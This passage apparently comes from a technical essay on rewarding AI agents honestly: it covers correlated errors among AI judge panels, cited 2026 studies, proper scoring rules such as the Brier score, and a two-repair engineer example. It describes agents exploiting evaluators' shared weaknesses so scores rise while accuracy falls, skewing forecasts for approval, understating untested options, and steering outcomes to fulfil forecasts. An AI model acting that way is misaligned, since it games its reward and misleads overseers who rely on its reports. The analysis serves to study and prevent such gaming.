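Adding evaluators helps only if their priors differ. If every engineer scores A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, the average scores are also 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent has as much reason to install A as before. If half of the engineers favour B just as strongly, the average scores are equal, and an agent with any concern for results follows its test result.

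AI evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. For $n$ evaluators whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, researchers estimate the equivalent number of independent evaluators as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their correlation of 0.39 made them equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through shared errors.

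Newer and more accurate models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate at choosing the better of two responses. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. A panel of six leading models and five weaker open ones was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, although its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of those three models, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

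Neither study trained an agent against its panel, which would give the agent a chance to learn the evaluators' shared weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which a model's reward for solving mathematics problems was the average score of four evaluators. The model's accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the panel's scores kept rising.

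### Scoring forecasts against facts

The engineer could also ask the agent for a probability instead of a repair, and later score that forecast against the facts. This replaces the engineer's opinion as the source of reward. The method needs a *strictly proper* scoring rule $S$, which *AlphaBet* (2026) defines as one where, for any true probabilities $g$ and any report $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim g}[S(g,Y)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim g}[S(p,Y)],$$

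with equality only when $p=g$. The agent's expected score is therefore highest when it reports what it really believes.

One such rule uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which the agent tries to keep low. After a test pointing to B, the agent thinks A has a 37% chance of being right. If it reports 37%, its expected Brier score is 0.23. If it reports 70% to match the engineer, the expected score rises to 0.34.

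The rule also rewards the agent for running the test, because doing so lowers its expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.14. Scored forecasts can therefore encourage both honesty and investigation, while pay that ignores the report, as in Prendergast's model, encourages only honesty.

A small incentive to win approval can still distort a forecast, because small departures from the truth barely reduce the agent's score. If the agent also earns a bonus of 0.1 times its stated probability for A, it will report 42% instead of 37%. The engineer would still choose B unless the bonus rate exceeded about 0.26.

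Training a model on how events turned out can improve its forecasts considerably. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to forecast real events from information available beforehand. Its Brier score improved by 27%, its calibration error halved, and it outperformed a model seven times its size. These results concern accuracy and calibration, so they do not show whether the model would resist an overseer who expected a particular answer.

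The choice of rule may still matter in practice. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that different proper rules have the same ideal report but can teach a model differently when training data are limited. Outcomes also arrive late, and each one provides little information. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that a 70% forecast can be checked only as part of a group, since about 30% of such events should fail to happen even if the forecasts are perfect. As with any reward for results, an agent that can influence the outcome may try to make its forecast come true. MONA avoids this risk by not rewarding later results.

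A forecast about an action can also go untested if nobody takes the action. In the two-repair example, exactly one repair works, so trying either one shows which one works. But if both might work or both might fail, an engineer who installs A learns nothing about B. An agent that wanted to please the engineer could report A's chances honestly and understate B's. The engineer would install A, and the false forecast would never count against the agent. To prevent this, the engineer would sometimes have to install the repair with the worse forecast and accept that more bugs would stay unfixed.
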